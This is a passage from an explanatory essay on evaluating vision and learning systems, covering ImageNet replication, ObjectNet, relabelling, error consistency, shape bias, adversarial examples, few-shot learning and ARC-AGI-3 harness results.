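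Every network did worse on them, by 11 to 14 points for most. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network that began the deep learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Sampling error was only about one point, so chance can't explain the drop. The obvious suspect was adaptive overfitting, since researchers had spent years choosing designs by their scores on the same validation images. But then later networks should have lost more than early ones, and they lost slightly less. The ranking hardly changed, and across all the networks

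new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

so each point gained on the old images came with slightly more than a point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues accept that reuse of the test set might have cost every network the same amount, which this comparison couldn't detect.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" concludes that the photographs in ImageNetV2 are slightly harder than the original ones, and shows that accuracy depends heavily on how the new images are chosen. The researchers recorded each candidate's selection frequency, the share of workers who said that it showed its class. ImageNetV2 has an average selection frequency of 0.73, close to the original images' 0.71. On a second set, limited to images with a frequency of at least 0.7, average accuracy was only 3.2 points lower than on the original images. On a third, made up of the most frequently selected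 images in each class, it was 2.1 points higher. Average accuracy varied by 14 points across the three new sets, even though the researchers had removed mislabelled pictures from all of them by hand.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching itself was flawed. They compare it to matching two piles of coins, one in which every coin always lands heads and one in which every coin is fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that gave ten heads, about one in 1,024. The kept coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but if flipped again they will land heads only about half the time.

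In the same way, about ten workers judged each Flickr candidate, so its measured frequency depended partly on chance. The unfiltered candidates were on average less clear than ImageNet's pictures, which had already passed a selection. A high measured frequency was therefore more likely to be due to chance for a candidate than for an ImageNet picture with the same frequency. In a simplified model that Engstrom and colleagues analyse, a share n / (n + α + β) of the new images has the intended frequencies when n workers judge each one. The rest are like the unfiltered pool, which α and β describe. With their illustrative values α = β = 2, ten workers give a share of 10/14, so 29% of the new images would be no clearer than the unfiltered candidates. With 40 workers, the figure would be 9%.

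They then had 40 workers judge each image again. The original photographs now averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the two sets no longer matched. After correcting for this difference and the remaining noise, they estimated that only 3.6 points of an average drop of 11.7 were unexplained, give or take 1.5. A different statistical correction left 4.6 points unexplained. They also showed the bias in the original data by matching the images with five of the workers' votes instead of ten, which increased the drop from 12 points to 14.

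The reply explains most of the drop, but the networks are still less accurate on the new photographs. Recht and colleagues meant to draw a second sample from the same distribution but, because of a subtle flaw, drew from one whose photographs people found a little less clear. Anyone who uses a photograph classifier will probably also apply it, by accident, to photographs from a slightly different distribution, where the ranking of networks is more likely to hold than their scores.

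### Comparing networks with people

Recht and colleagues tested on a small scale whether people also do worse on new photographs, using another new test set they had built for CIFAR-10. On the images that networks found hardest, people's average accuracy did not differ significantly between the old and new sets. This suggests that the new CIFAR-10 pictures were harder only for networks. The same may not be true of ImageNet, where Engstrom and colleagues found that workers recognised the new pictures less often.

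ImageNet is a poor test of people because few people know its 1,000 classes, which include 120 breeds of dog. Russakovsky and colleagues report error rates of 5.1% and 12.0% for two trained annotators, who had five guesses for each image. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives 3.57% as the lowest error reported for a network in 2015. News that machines had overtaken people on ImageNet was based on comparisons like this one. The gap between the two annotators' error rates was far larger than the gap between the better annotator and the network.

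Scoring people against a single official label also puts them at a disadvantage. Someone who names the military uniform in a picture labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, is correct but gets marked wrong, while a network trained on ImageNet may have learned to choose the helmet label. A fair comparison needs a list of all the acceptable answers, which Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues produced in 2020. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that the list covers 20,000 of the validation images, roughly 20% of which have more than one valid label. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) describes the scoring that Shankar and colleagues recommend. Testers leave out problematic images, accept any answer that the labellers marked as correct or unclear, and average the results over classes. Accepting unclear answers is lenient, but the same rule applies to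 people and networks.

Such lists change how bad the remaining errors look. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) summarises a study of the mistakes strong networks still made on ImageNet. Nearly half were valid alternative labels, but about 40% were errors a human reviewer could easily see.

### ObjectNet

In 2019 Andrei Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet, which was meant to differ from the original ImageNet photographs, whereas ImageNetV2 was meant to resemble them. ObjectNet has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of household and everyday object. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) notes that the objects vary more in rotation, size, contrast and how much of them is hidden. ObjectNet pictures usually show several objects, while ImageNet pictures often show one by itself. The licence forbids tuning a model on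 the images, which should keep them useful as a test.

ObjectNet has 18,574 images in the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet. The best networks of the time did about 40–45% worse on these images than on ImageNet. The classes had the same names in both datasets, so the networks had learned something narrower than the everyday meaning of words like "chair" and "teapot".

*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises Barbu and colleagues for running the networks on whole cluttered scenes instead of on the part of the picture that contained the object. A network that names the table under a teapot has failed to guess which object the tester meant, but it may recognise teapots well. Some of the drop in accuracy must come from this. But cropping the pictures also removes surroundings that networks, like people, use to recognise things. When Volkov and colleagues cut ImageNet photographs down to single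 objects, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 58.0%. With crops that kept as much background as possible without including another marked object, it was 77.8%.

### Where current models stand

By 2026 many people used multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, to identify objects. These models are awkward to compare with classifiers because they reply in words. Kisel and colleagues show that the score depends heavily on how the tester handles the reply. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, scored 43.4% on the original labels when it had to pick from a list of 1,000 names and any other wording counted as wrong. It scored 52.7% when a program replaced answers that weren't on the list with the closest listed name, and 62.0% when the model answered freely and the program matched each answer to a listed name. Multiple-choice tests with four options give even higher scores,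 especially if the wrong options are random.

Volkov and colleagues tested several models with their new labels. These are the accuracies in per cent, leaving out images with no valid class:

| Model | Old labels | New labels | One class, old label confirmed | One class, old label rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet's labels | 91.3 | 91.4 | 96.9 | 35.6 |
| SigLIP2-g, which matches images with text | 86.7 | 89.0 | 94.2 | 42.6 |
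| GPT-5.4, multimodal | 72.5 | 77.6 | 80.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 4, multimodal | 69.5 | 74.9 | 77.2 | 45.9 |

Kisel and colleagues concluded that much of the apparent weakness of multimodal models came from bad labels and bad test procedures. In their 625 classes, which leave out most of the wildlife that only experts can identify, the new labels narrowed the gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 from 13.7 points to 7.7. On the full set, the gap between GPT-5.4 and EVA-02 narrows only from 18.8 points to 13.7. That gap is 16 points even on the 28,685 images where the old and new annotators agree on a single class, so wrong labels can't be the main reason for it. GPT-5.4 does better than EVA-02 only where the old label was wrong.

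The new labels aren't fully independent of the models either. Annotators could see suggestions from an image-and-text model while they worked, and from multimodal models in a later round. In one trial, Kisel and colleagues had annotators review images on which GPT-4o disagreed with them, without telling them which answers came from a model. The annotators adopted or added GPT-4o's answer in about half the cases. Many of those changes were surely improvements, but a test whose labels come partly from one kind of model may favour models of that kind.

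Volkov and colleagues report how often GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g gave the same answer on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, and how often that answer differed from the label. These rates imply that each model matches the official labels on at least 60% of ImageNetV2 and at least 58% of the ObjectNet images in shared classes. These bounds are too loose to determine how much of the original drop remains. They also estimate that each set has at least 436 wrong labels, because the models' shared answers differ from the labels more often there than on relabelled ImageNet. But this estimate assumes that the models make shared mistakes equally often on every dataset, which may not hold for ObjectNet because its makers chose difficult photographs.

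### What agreement with the labels supports

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* asks when a better score on ImageNet is evidence of progress on image classification in general. For years, better scores did go along with such progress. Beyer and colleagues compared networks' accuracy on the original labels with their accuracy on a more careful set they collected themselves. Each point gained on the original labels came with about 0.86 of a point on the new labels among the weaker half of the networks, but 0.51 among the stronger half. A growing part of the improvement was in predicting the labels that ImageNet's procedure would have recorded.

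The kind of picture also affects accuracy. Volkov and colleagues marked the objects that were toys, drawings or other imitations. EfficientNetV2, a classifier trained on labelled photographs, scored 88.8% on all single-class images but 79.0% on 410 images that showed one class in this form. GPT-5.4 fell from 77.9% to 75.6%, which could be chance with so few images.

EVA-02's 91.4% therefore supports a fairly narrow claim. It covers photographs that were on the web by 2012, that a search engine returned for one of 1,000 nouns, and that crowd workers approved. If such a photograph shows any of the 1,000 classes, EVA-02 will usually name something that a team of seven trained European annotators also marked in it. To make the same claim about pictures from a warehouse camera, someone would have to label a sample of those pictures and report the labellers' instructions.

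## Checking whether a vision model errs as people do

A network that matches people's labels on 90% of photographs can still fail on a quite different set of photographs from the ones people find hard. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes, which are objects filled in with solid black, in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026). ViT-B/16, a classifier trained on labelled photographs, and GPT-5.5 each named 61 of the 80 correctly. But by the paper's figures, GPT-5.5 and a typical person were both right or both wrong on about 81% of the pictures, compared with about 70% for ViT-B/16 and a typical person.

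So the two models had the same score but computed different functions. Which is better depends on the use. A designer who wants to predict how people will read a chart needs a model that makes the same errors they do. A model used to check a person's work is better if its errors differ from that person's, because it may catch what they missed.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate observers agree on most pictures even if they work in unrelated ways, because both are usually right. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed a measure, error consistency, that corrects for this expected agreement by applying Cohen's kappa (1960) to whether each answer is right or wrong.

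If two observers are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the share of items on which they should agree, both right or both wrong, is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If c_obs is the share on which they actually agree, then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Two observers who are each 90% correct would agree on 82% of items by chance (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). If they actually agree on 86%, κ is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Out of 100 pictures, each observer gets ten wrong, and they share three of those errors instead of the one expected by chance. If they shared all ten, κ would be 1.

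Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that when two observers are equally accurate, κ equals the share of answers one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement. A κ of 0.22 therefore corresponds to one observer copying 22% of the answers.

The measure ignores which wrong answer each observer gives. If one calls a cat a dog and the other calls it an oven, they count as agreeing. A difference in accuracy also limits how high κ can be. Suppose a person is right on 60% of some blurry pictures and a network on 90%. They must disagree on at least 30%, so κ can't exceed 0.12 / 0.42, or about 0.29. If the network makes no errors at all, κ is zero no matter which pictures the person gets wrong.

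Even a κ of 1 wouldn't show that two observers work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that always produce the same list by different steps.

### Shape against texture

In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people and networks rely on shape or texture when the two conflict. They used a program to give the object in one picture the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape about 96% of the time, while standard networks trained on ImageNet tended to choose the texture.

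This percentage, called shape bias, leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. If a network's answers matched the shape on 87 pictures, the texture on 13 and neither on the other 1,100, its shape bias would be 87%. The figure is therefore hard to interpret without the network's accuracy.

The 2020 paper compared errors on the same pictures, one picture at a time. On the pictures with conflicting cues, people had an average κ of 0.331 with each other. The κ with people was 0.068 for ResNet-50, a standard network, and 0.080 for AlexNet, which was by then eight years old. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the visual cortex, had a κ of 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50. Across sixteen networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to make errors more like people's on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or pictures with conflicting cues. On ordinary photographs,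 the more accurate networks tended to make errors less like people's.

Part of the gap comes from the measure. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low consistency at least partly to large differences in accuracy between people and networks. On silhouettes, for example, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%, which limits κ to about 0.56. The networks still scored well below that limit on the conflicting pictures, although accuracies differed there too.

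Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues extended the comparison to 52 models in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). They used 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise or inverted colours, and usually had four to six people judge each set. People were more consistent with each other than the models were with people.

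Klein and colleagues checked how much of this could be due to chance by repeatedly resampling the recorded answers and recalculating every κ. The gap between people and models remained, but every model's confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. Their simulations show that even 400 pictures can leave an interval about 0.2 wide. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, on pictures hard enough to keep accuracy near 75%.

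### A large network and a blurred picture

In 2023 Google researchers trained ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) lists the model's alignment with human perception of shape and texture among the benefits of scale. When an image's shape and texture suggested different classes, the model chose shape 87% of the time, then a record for a classifier.

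Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, compare it with other models on the 2021 pictures:

| Observer | κ with people | Shape choices | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 87% | 80% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
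| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, on blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

OpenCLIP, a much smaller network trained to match pictures with captions, chose texture far more often than ViT-22B did, yet its errors were about as close to people's as ViT-22B's were. Shape bias and error consistency measure different things, so a high score on one isn't evidence of a high score on the other.

Researchers had suggested that Imagen's errors were more human-like because it had learned to generate pictures. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they blurred OpenCLIP's test pictures without retraining the model, its shape choices rose from 60% to 96% and its κ rose from 0.28 to 0.37. That halves the distance between Imagen and people.

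A likely reason is that the optics of the eye and the first stages of visual processing also remove fine detail when people see a picture for only a fifth of a second. Wolff and colleagues chose the amount of blur using benchmark results, so some of the improvement could come from tuning. But a filter based on measurements of human vision from 1979 gave a κ almost as high, at 0.365. The blur also lowered the network's accuracy to the human average, which makes a high κ easier to reach.

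Wolff and colleagues calculate that the highest κ any model could have with people on this benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. Above that accuracy, the maximum κ falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. A developer therefore can't claim both that a model is far more accurate than people on such pictures and that it makes the same mistakes.

### Errors and similarity judgements in current models

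*LAION-C* (2025) introduces a set of distorted pictures for testing models trained on web-scale data. It reports κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 and describes the differences from people as still quite large. In Athreya and Malladi's more recent study, people named 71.9% of the silhouettes correctly and had an average κ of 0.489 with each other. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four of those also reached that κ: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

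Newer models didn't always make errors more like people's. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest κ, 0.589, while its successor, Opus 4.7, was slightly more accurate but had a κ of 0.329. With only 80 pictures, much of that difference could be chance. The pictures and the people's answers have also been public since 2019, so recent models may have trained on them. A safer conclusion is that accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model's errors resembled people's.

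A model can also resemble people on one task but not on another. In a second test, the models saw three objects and picked the one least like the other two. The only right answer is the one people choose. The best of the 45 models, GPT-5.5, matched the majority choice on 56% of 500 triplets. Always picking the same position would match it on 39%, and asking people again gives the same majority choice about 86% of the time. A model's rank on one of the study's four tasks was only weakly related to its rank on the others.

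Researchers use the same task to study a network's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each picture before giving an answer. Of three pictures, the two with the most similar lists are paired, and the third is the network's odd one out. If the network's choices match people's, it groups the objects in a similar way, at least as far as these comparisons show.

People's odd-one-out choices can also serve as training data. In a 2025 article in Nature, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a model to imitate these choices, used it to produce similar judgements for many more pictures, and adjusted existing vision models to fit them. The adjusted models agreed better with people about both fine and broad categories, and did better on several tests that gave few examples or used data unlike the training data, so training can make representations more human-like without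 making the model larger. Most of the judgements used in training came from the imitating model, so only new judgements from people can show how well the method worked.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

An attacker can fool a network with the same method used to train it, by keeping the parameters fixed and changing the pixels to raise the loss. In a well-known example, a change too small for people to notice made a network label an image of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

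*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) explains that such adversarial images, when made to fool one network, often fool others, which even give the same wrong label. This much agreement makes it unlikely that the images exploit accidental quirks of a particular network, as many researchers first thought.

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment that suggests a better explanation. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum post about adversarial images, illustrates it with birds and bicycles. You train an ordinary network to tell them apart. Then you alter each bird photograph slightly until the network classifies it as a bicycle, and label it "bicycle". You alter the bicycle photographs in the same way and label them "bird". To a person, every label in the new collection is wrong. Finally, you train a second network on this collection alone and test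 it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

Networks trained in this way did well on the normal test set, even though they had learned to call things that look like birds "bicycle". If the alterations were meaningless, the networks should have done badly. The alterations must have contained patterns that people don't notice but that also occur in ordinary photographs of bicycles and help to identify them.

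Unlike random labels, these wrong-looking labels followed a real pattern in the pixels. In a related experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed such patterns from the training pictures. Networks trained on the altered pictures were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

So a network can do well on a test set by using information that people don't use, and the test score won't show it because the test photographs contain the same information. This explanation is compatible with the geometric one from the two-spheres experiment, where errors were extremely rare but close to almost every point. A network may use such information and also have small mistakes in its boundary between classes.

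In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues made model metamers, which are images that look different to people from an original image but get almost the same response from the network. Adversarial images, by contrast, look unchanged to people but get a different response. To make a metamer, a program starts from noise and adjusts the image until a chosen layer of the network responds almost exactly as it does to, say, a photograph of a dog. The network then labels both images "dog".

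People often couldn't recognise metamers made from a network's later layers, and many other networks couldn't either. Each network was therefore insensitive to differences that affect recognition by people, and often by other networks.

### Are the hidden patterns real?

The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows that at least some of these patterns are more than noise, but Buckner argues that this doesn't make them features of the objects in the pictures. They could be artefacts, which carry information but come partly from the method of observation. A lens flare in a photograph shows roughly where the light came from, but its shape depends on the lens. Buckner used to get visual migraines on a cycling route in Germany where sunlight flickered through the trees. While he lived there, the zigzag pattern in his vision was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but it was not a property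 of the forest.

We can't dismiss a pattern just because people can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. Those contrasts may explain why a mating display works.

Buckner connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet we expect future emeralds to be green. This is the same problem as choosing between f(x) = x and the odd cubic that fitted the same three points. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave us a sense of similarity that helped our ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this gives us a reason to trust the features we notice, but not to reject others that also predict well.

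He suggests three ways to make progress: classify the hidden patterns and trace each kind to the design choices that produce it, check whether different methods find the same pattern, and test whether changing the pattern changes the phenomenon being studied. If researchers could produce a chosen protein fold by altering a pattern a network had found, it would be hard to call the pattern an artefact. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because networks with quite different designs can share most of their errors, as CORnet-S and ResNet-50 do.

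Buckner's question matters most in science, where nobody can settle it by asking people what they see. For a photograph, people's judgments determine the right label. A hidden pattern may help predict those judgments, but it can't show that they are wrong. If a few altered pixels make a network label a picture of a panda "gibbon", the network is wrong, because the picture still shows a panda. But nature determines how a protein folds, so a hidden pattern there could be a discovery even if no one can see or understand it.

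### Small changes can mislead people too

Such changes can sometimes mislead people too. Buckner describes a 2018 study by Elsayed and colleagues, who altered pictures slightly and found that people with limited time to look could be misled, for example into seeing a cat as a dog. In 2019 Zhou and Firestone showed people images that looked like nonsense but that networks classified with confidence. When asked which label a computer would choose, people guessed correctly more often than chance for most of the images. This shows that the networks' labels weren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that people make the same mistakes, because they were only guessing the computer's answer.

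Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo found stronger effects. They used adversarially trained networks, which learn to classify pictures correctly even after the most damaging change of a limited size. They searched for changes that would fool these networks and showed people the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds. The changes altered people's answers too, while random changes of the same size had no effect.

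The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. By this measure, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and the changes that swayed people measured up to 30. A change of 30 is modest for a whole picture, but it is three times the largest change used in the networks' adversarial training. People and ordinary networks therefore seem to differ in how large a change it takes to mislead them and in which changes mislead them.

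*Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes this as a sign that better training can bring networks' class boundaries close to people's. One commenter replied that adversarial training only treats symptoms. The method needs a rule for which changes the attacker may make, and it assumes that none of them alters the right label. That assumption is reasonable for tiny changes to a photograph, but it gives little guidance for unfamiliar kinds of input.

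### Does scale alone make vision human-like?

The same commenter argued that networks rely too much on fine detail. Another replied that large networks stop doing this, probably referring to ViT-22B. The first then asked whether size alone had made the difference, or whether researchers had also changed the training to do well on a known test. The available evidence can't fully separate these explanations, but it rules out size as the only cause.

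The best evidence that larger models are more like people comes from *VFA* (2024), which measured the range of detail that models use to recognise objects. People use a range about one octave wide, meaning that the finest detail in it is half the size of the coarsest. Larger models tended to use narrower ranges, closer to the human one, and extrapolating the trend suggests that a model with about 31 billion parameters would match the human width. But the models also differed in design and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

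Other comparisons show no such trend. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that in vision-language models, the size of the language part didn't predict shape bias, and the largest models overall didn't have the highest shape bias. GPT-4V had one of the lowest. The study provides less evidence on the size of the vision part.

Training data can change the result even when model size stays the same. In *VFA*, further training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes made models' frequency bands wider and less human-like. Models first trained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes had bands much closer to people's.

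The training method probably matters as well. ViT-B/16 and CLIP-B/32 are transformers of similar size, and their accuracies on Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test were 76.2% and 75.0%. But CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, had a κ of 0.453 with people, about twice ViT-B/16's 0.218. The two models also trained on different data, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the method.

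Finally, developers can raise a shape score directly. ResNet-50 reached a shape bias of 78% after researchers retrained it on pictures with added noise. Wolff and colleagues got 80% from ResNet-101, a slightly larger version, just by blurring the test pictures. Both networks are far smaller than ViT-22B, which scored 87%.

ViT-22B's developers included Geirhos and certainly knew about the shape test, but there is no evidence that they trained the model to do well on it. The model was very large, but its training set was also very large and varied, so its score can't be credited to size alone. Its κ of 0.26 is also no higher than that of the much smaller OpenCLIP network. To measure the effect of size, researchers would have to train networks of several sizes on the same pictures with the same method, then compare their errors with people's on pictures where their accuracies are similar.

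## Checking whether a system learns new tasks as people do

The testers kept the chess network's parameters fixed while it played Horde, a game new to it, and counted how many of its moves were legal, so the network had no chance to learn the game. But we call a person a quick learner when they do well with an unfamiliar game, tool or language after a little practice. In a test of that ability, each item is a whole task, and the result is a learning curve, which shows how well the learner does after each amount of practice.

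Testers have to decide how different a task must be to count as new. Peng and Zhu (2026), in *Acquiring Human-Like Data-Efficient Mechanics Prediction from Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to find the path that lets an object slide from one point to another in the least time. After practising with three end points close together, the network found nearly the right path for many other end points. They call this human-like because so few "observations" were enough. But each observation was a complete problem that the network attempted repeatedly in a simulator. The new problems differed only in the position of the end point, which the network received as an input, so it had learned one task over a wider range.

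### Rules, similarity and Bayesian models

*Unifying Principles of Generalization* (Wu, Meder and Schulz, 2025) defines generalization as applying existing knowledge to new, unfamiliar situations. Psychologists long disagreed about how people do this. Some thought that people use rules. For example, someone who defines a sandwich as food flattened between two pieces of bread can classify a grilled cheese at once, but will have trouble with open sandwiches. People can combine a few rules to cover many cases, but the right rule is hard to find among endless possibilities.

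Others thought that people compare a new case with cases they remember. Their best-known result is Roger Shepard's 1987 law that people's chance of responding to a new thing as they do to a familiar one falls exponentially with the psychological distance between the two. Shepard measured that distance by how often people confuse one with the other. If people respond the same way half the time at a distance of one unit, they do so a quarter of the time at two units and an eighth at three.

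Wu and colleagues report that psychologists have largely settled on models that combine the two ideas, often by using Bayes' rule. The learner considers many possible rules and weighs each rule h by

p(h | X) ∝ p(h) · p(X | h)

Here X is the set of examples, p(h) is how plausible the rule seemed beforehand, and p(X | h) is how probable the examples are if the rule is right. When someone picks the examples from the category, narrow rules that fit them gain an advantage. Suppose a teacher gives 2, 8, 16 and 64 as members of a category of whole numbers from 1 to 100. That range contains 50 even numbers but only 7 powers of two. If the teacher picked at random from the category, the four examples are (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600, times as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers". A learner who first thought "even numbers" a hundred times more plausible should now prefer "powers of two".

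People can therefore learn a category from a handful of examples, but only if the right rule is among those they consider. The prior, p(h), plays the same role as inductive bias in a network. Someone who needs few examples may have a better way of learning, or may just have started with a better list of rules.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed in 2019 that a system's intelligence is its skill-acquisition efficiency. His reason for not measuring skill alone was that developers can buy skill. They can write the solution into the program, or they can supply so much training data that little in the test is new. In simplified form, each task contributes

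skill × difficulty of generalization / (prior knowledge + experience)

to the measure. Prior knowledge is whatever part of the solution the system had before it started, and experience is the information it gained from practice. The difficulty is high when the test differs greatly from the practice, and close to zero when the test repeats it. AlphaZero became extremely skilled at chess, but it needed 44 million games, so its efficiency was low.

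Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs that would solve the task. No general method can compute those lengths, so testers have to use substitutes. They choose tasks that require only knowledge nearly everyone has, count how much practice each learner gets, and try to keep the tasks out of the training data.

### Hours of play in Frostbite

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared people with networks that DeepMind and others had trained to play Atari video games. The original 2015 system used a separate network for each of 49 games and reached human level on 29. It did badly at Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must get inside before time runs out.

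| Player | Time spent playing | Score, compared with the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| Professional player | about 2 hours | 100% |
| Original network | 924 hours | under 10% |
| Improved network, early in training | 2 hours | under 3.5% |
| The same network | 116 hours | 19% |
| The same network | 231 hours | 46% |

Random play scores about 1.5%. The improved network eventually reached 83%, and another version reached 96%. Two of the paper's authors each watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and within 20 minutes of play both had beaten the professional's average of 4,335 points, scoring 7,810 and 6,710. This was an informal trial with two players, but the difference in practice time is too large for that to matter much.

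Prior knowledge is the bigger problem with the comparison. Each network started with random parameters and had to learn from the pixels that the screen showed objects. People already know that objects persist, that a figure running about probably has goals, and that falling into icy water is bad. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much such knowledge helps by redrawing a simple video game to hide the familiar cues. People took over twenty minutes to finish the redrawn game, compared with about two for the original.

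The 924-hour figure is also for one method from 2015. A 2021 system called EfficientZero learns a model of each game and plans with it, and it didn't start with any knowledge of objects either. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median result was better than the human score.

Lake and colleagues describe another test, changing the goal of the game, which depends less on counting hours. A person who can play Frostbite can also try to get the lowest possible score, touch every ice floe exactly once, or beat a friend by just a little. The original network had learned which actions raise the score, so it would have needed retraining for a new goal. The player's experience of the game stays the same, so the test shows whether the player can use that experience for a different goal.

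### From Breakout to Pong, and from one invented language to another

In the video games Breakout and Pong, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, left and right in Breakout and up and down in Pong. Someone who has learned to line the paddle up with the ball in one game can see what to do in the other, but a network trained on Pong took longer to learn Breakout than an untrained one.

In *A theory of relation learning and cross-domain generalization*, Doumas, Puebla and colleagues (2022) argue that people transfer what they know by analogy between relations. For example, "the ball is to the left of the paddle" in Breakout corresponds to "the ball is above the paddle" in Pong. Their computer model learned such relations from inputs that didn't contain them, used them to learn Breakout, and could then play Pong on first exposure. This shows that relations are enough for the transfer,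 but not that people do it the same way, and the model's designers had built it to represent relations and draw analogies. The human comparison was also small, with two novices who played 300 games of Breakout before moving to Pong.

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tried giving an ordinary network practice in learning, which is called meta-learning. They used tiny invented languages for describing coloured dots. Suppose "dax" means a red dot, "lug" means a blue one, and "dax fep" means three red dots. Most people will work out that "lug fep" means three blue dots. Networks trained on a single language often fail on such new combinations. Lake and Baroni instead trained a transformer on a long series of languages, with the words changing meaning from one language to the next. Memorising the meanings didn't help, so the network had to work them out from the examples given with each question.

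On new languages, the network was about as accurate as people and made similar kinds of mistakes. But it failed when the right answer was longer than any in its training, or when a sentence had an unfamiliar structure. Each language was a new task for the people in the experiment, whereas the network had already trained on other languages from the same distribution. So the experiment shows that a standard network can learn to combine words as people do, and also that training can turn "learning a new task" into an in-distribution problem.

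### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a test that applies his idea to unfamiliar games. Each game is a small, abstract, turn-based world with no instructions, so the player has to explore to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize designed the games to need only basic knowledge that everyone has.

ARC-AGI-3 measures experience by counting actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that most tests record how much computation a system used, while a count of actions shows how much contact with the game it needed. About 500 members of the public tried the games before the release. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, so it leaves out players who failed. ARC Prize reports that people can solve every game, but this doesn't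 mean that every person could.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, every leading model scored below 1% on it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, and published two very different sets of results.

The difference came from the harness, the program that connects a model to the test. A harness gives the model the state of the game, sends back the model's action, and determines how much of the model's earlier work remains available to it. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features compress long conversations and preserve the model's reasoning between requests in a form outsiders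 can't read.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

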